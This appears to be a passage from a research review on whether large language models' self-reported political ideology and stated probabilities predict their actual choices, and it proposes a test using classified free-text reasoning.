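In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared the political responses of 43 models with those of real voters, legislators and justices. The models answered 46 survey questions as a US voter, voted on 1,221 bills as a member of Congress and decided 1,749 Supreme Court cases as a judge. In the survey, all the models fell on the Democratic side, and some were more liberal than the average strong Democrat. On the bills, they mostly fell between the two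 parties on the main left–right dimension but were liberal on a second dimension about civil rights. As judges, they were to the left of the moderate conservatives but often agreed with both sides at similar rates.

Individual models also changed position between the survey and the bills. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most liberal models in the survey but among the most conservative on the bills, and Phi 3.5 MoE showed the reverse pattern. Such reversals should be rare if survey answers predict votes well, but two examples don't show how common they are.

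This is an imperfect comparison of self-reports with behaviour. The votes were hypothetical one-word answers, hardly more like actions than the survey answers were. The topics and the human comparison group also changed as the role went from voter to legislator to judge. Real legislators vote with a party, while the model sees only a description of the bill. The results do show that the model's measured ideology depends heavily on which political questions a researcher asks, even when every answer is a choice from a fixed list.

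Self-reports also can't predict a model's choices if it stays neutral on almost every general question. Gu and colleagues excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet from their comparison because it avoided taking sides on an average of 84% of the general questions, although it did make choices in concrete situations.

### Could classified text predict choices better?

None of these studies tests whether a classifier's rating of a model's free text predicts its later choices better than the model's own rating does, and there may be no such study yet. Several come close. Taubenfeld and colleagues classified free text, but the text was the behaviour they were trying to predict. In *From Heard to Lived Opinions* (2026), agents in a simulated economy decide how much to work and consume and write an opinion about their society. They give the decision and the opinion in one answer and are instructed to take the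 decision into account when writing the opinion, so any agreement between the two could come from that instruction.

Blandfort and Pawar came closest to comparing the two methods. They asked models to predict their own conduct and designed a procedure for sampling it. A second model turns the description of a situation into concrete scenes, the tested model acts them out, and a grader decides whether it took the action in question. Self-predictions can then be compared with graded text from the same model. But the text shows the model acting out a situation rather than giving an opinion.

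Smolin and Wilder's prompts told the models to write out their reasoning before every answer, which would make a direct test fairly easy. A researcher could delete the final number from a model's answer about a patient and have a classifier estimate from the reasoning how likely the model thinks the disease is. The researcher could then compare how well the classifier's estimate and the deleted number predict the 13 decisions that the model made about the same patient in other conversations. Both measurements would come from the same answer, so only the method would differ.

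It isn't obvious whether the number or the reasoning would better predict what a model does. The number is precise, while the reasoning may only list points on both sides. But Yamin and colleagues found that models act on information that their stated probabilities leave out, and some of that information may appear in the reasoning. The researcher could then repeat the test with versions of a wealth tax and budget recommendations, and also have the model write a post about each version for other readers. If the posts predicted the recommendations better than the ratings did, the preference for classified text would have the direct support from model behavior that it now lacks.
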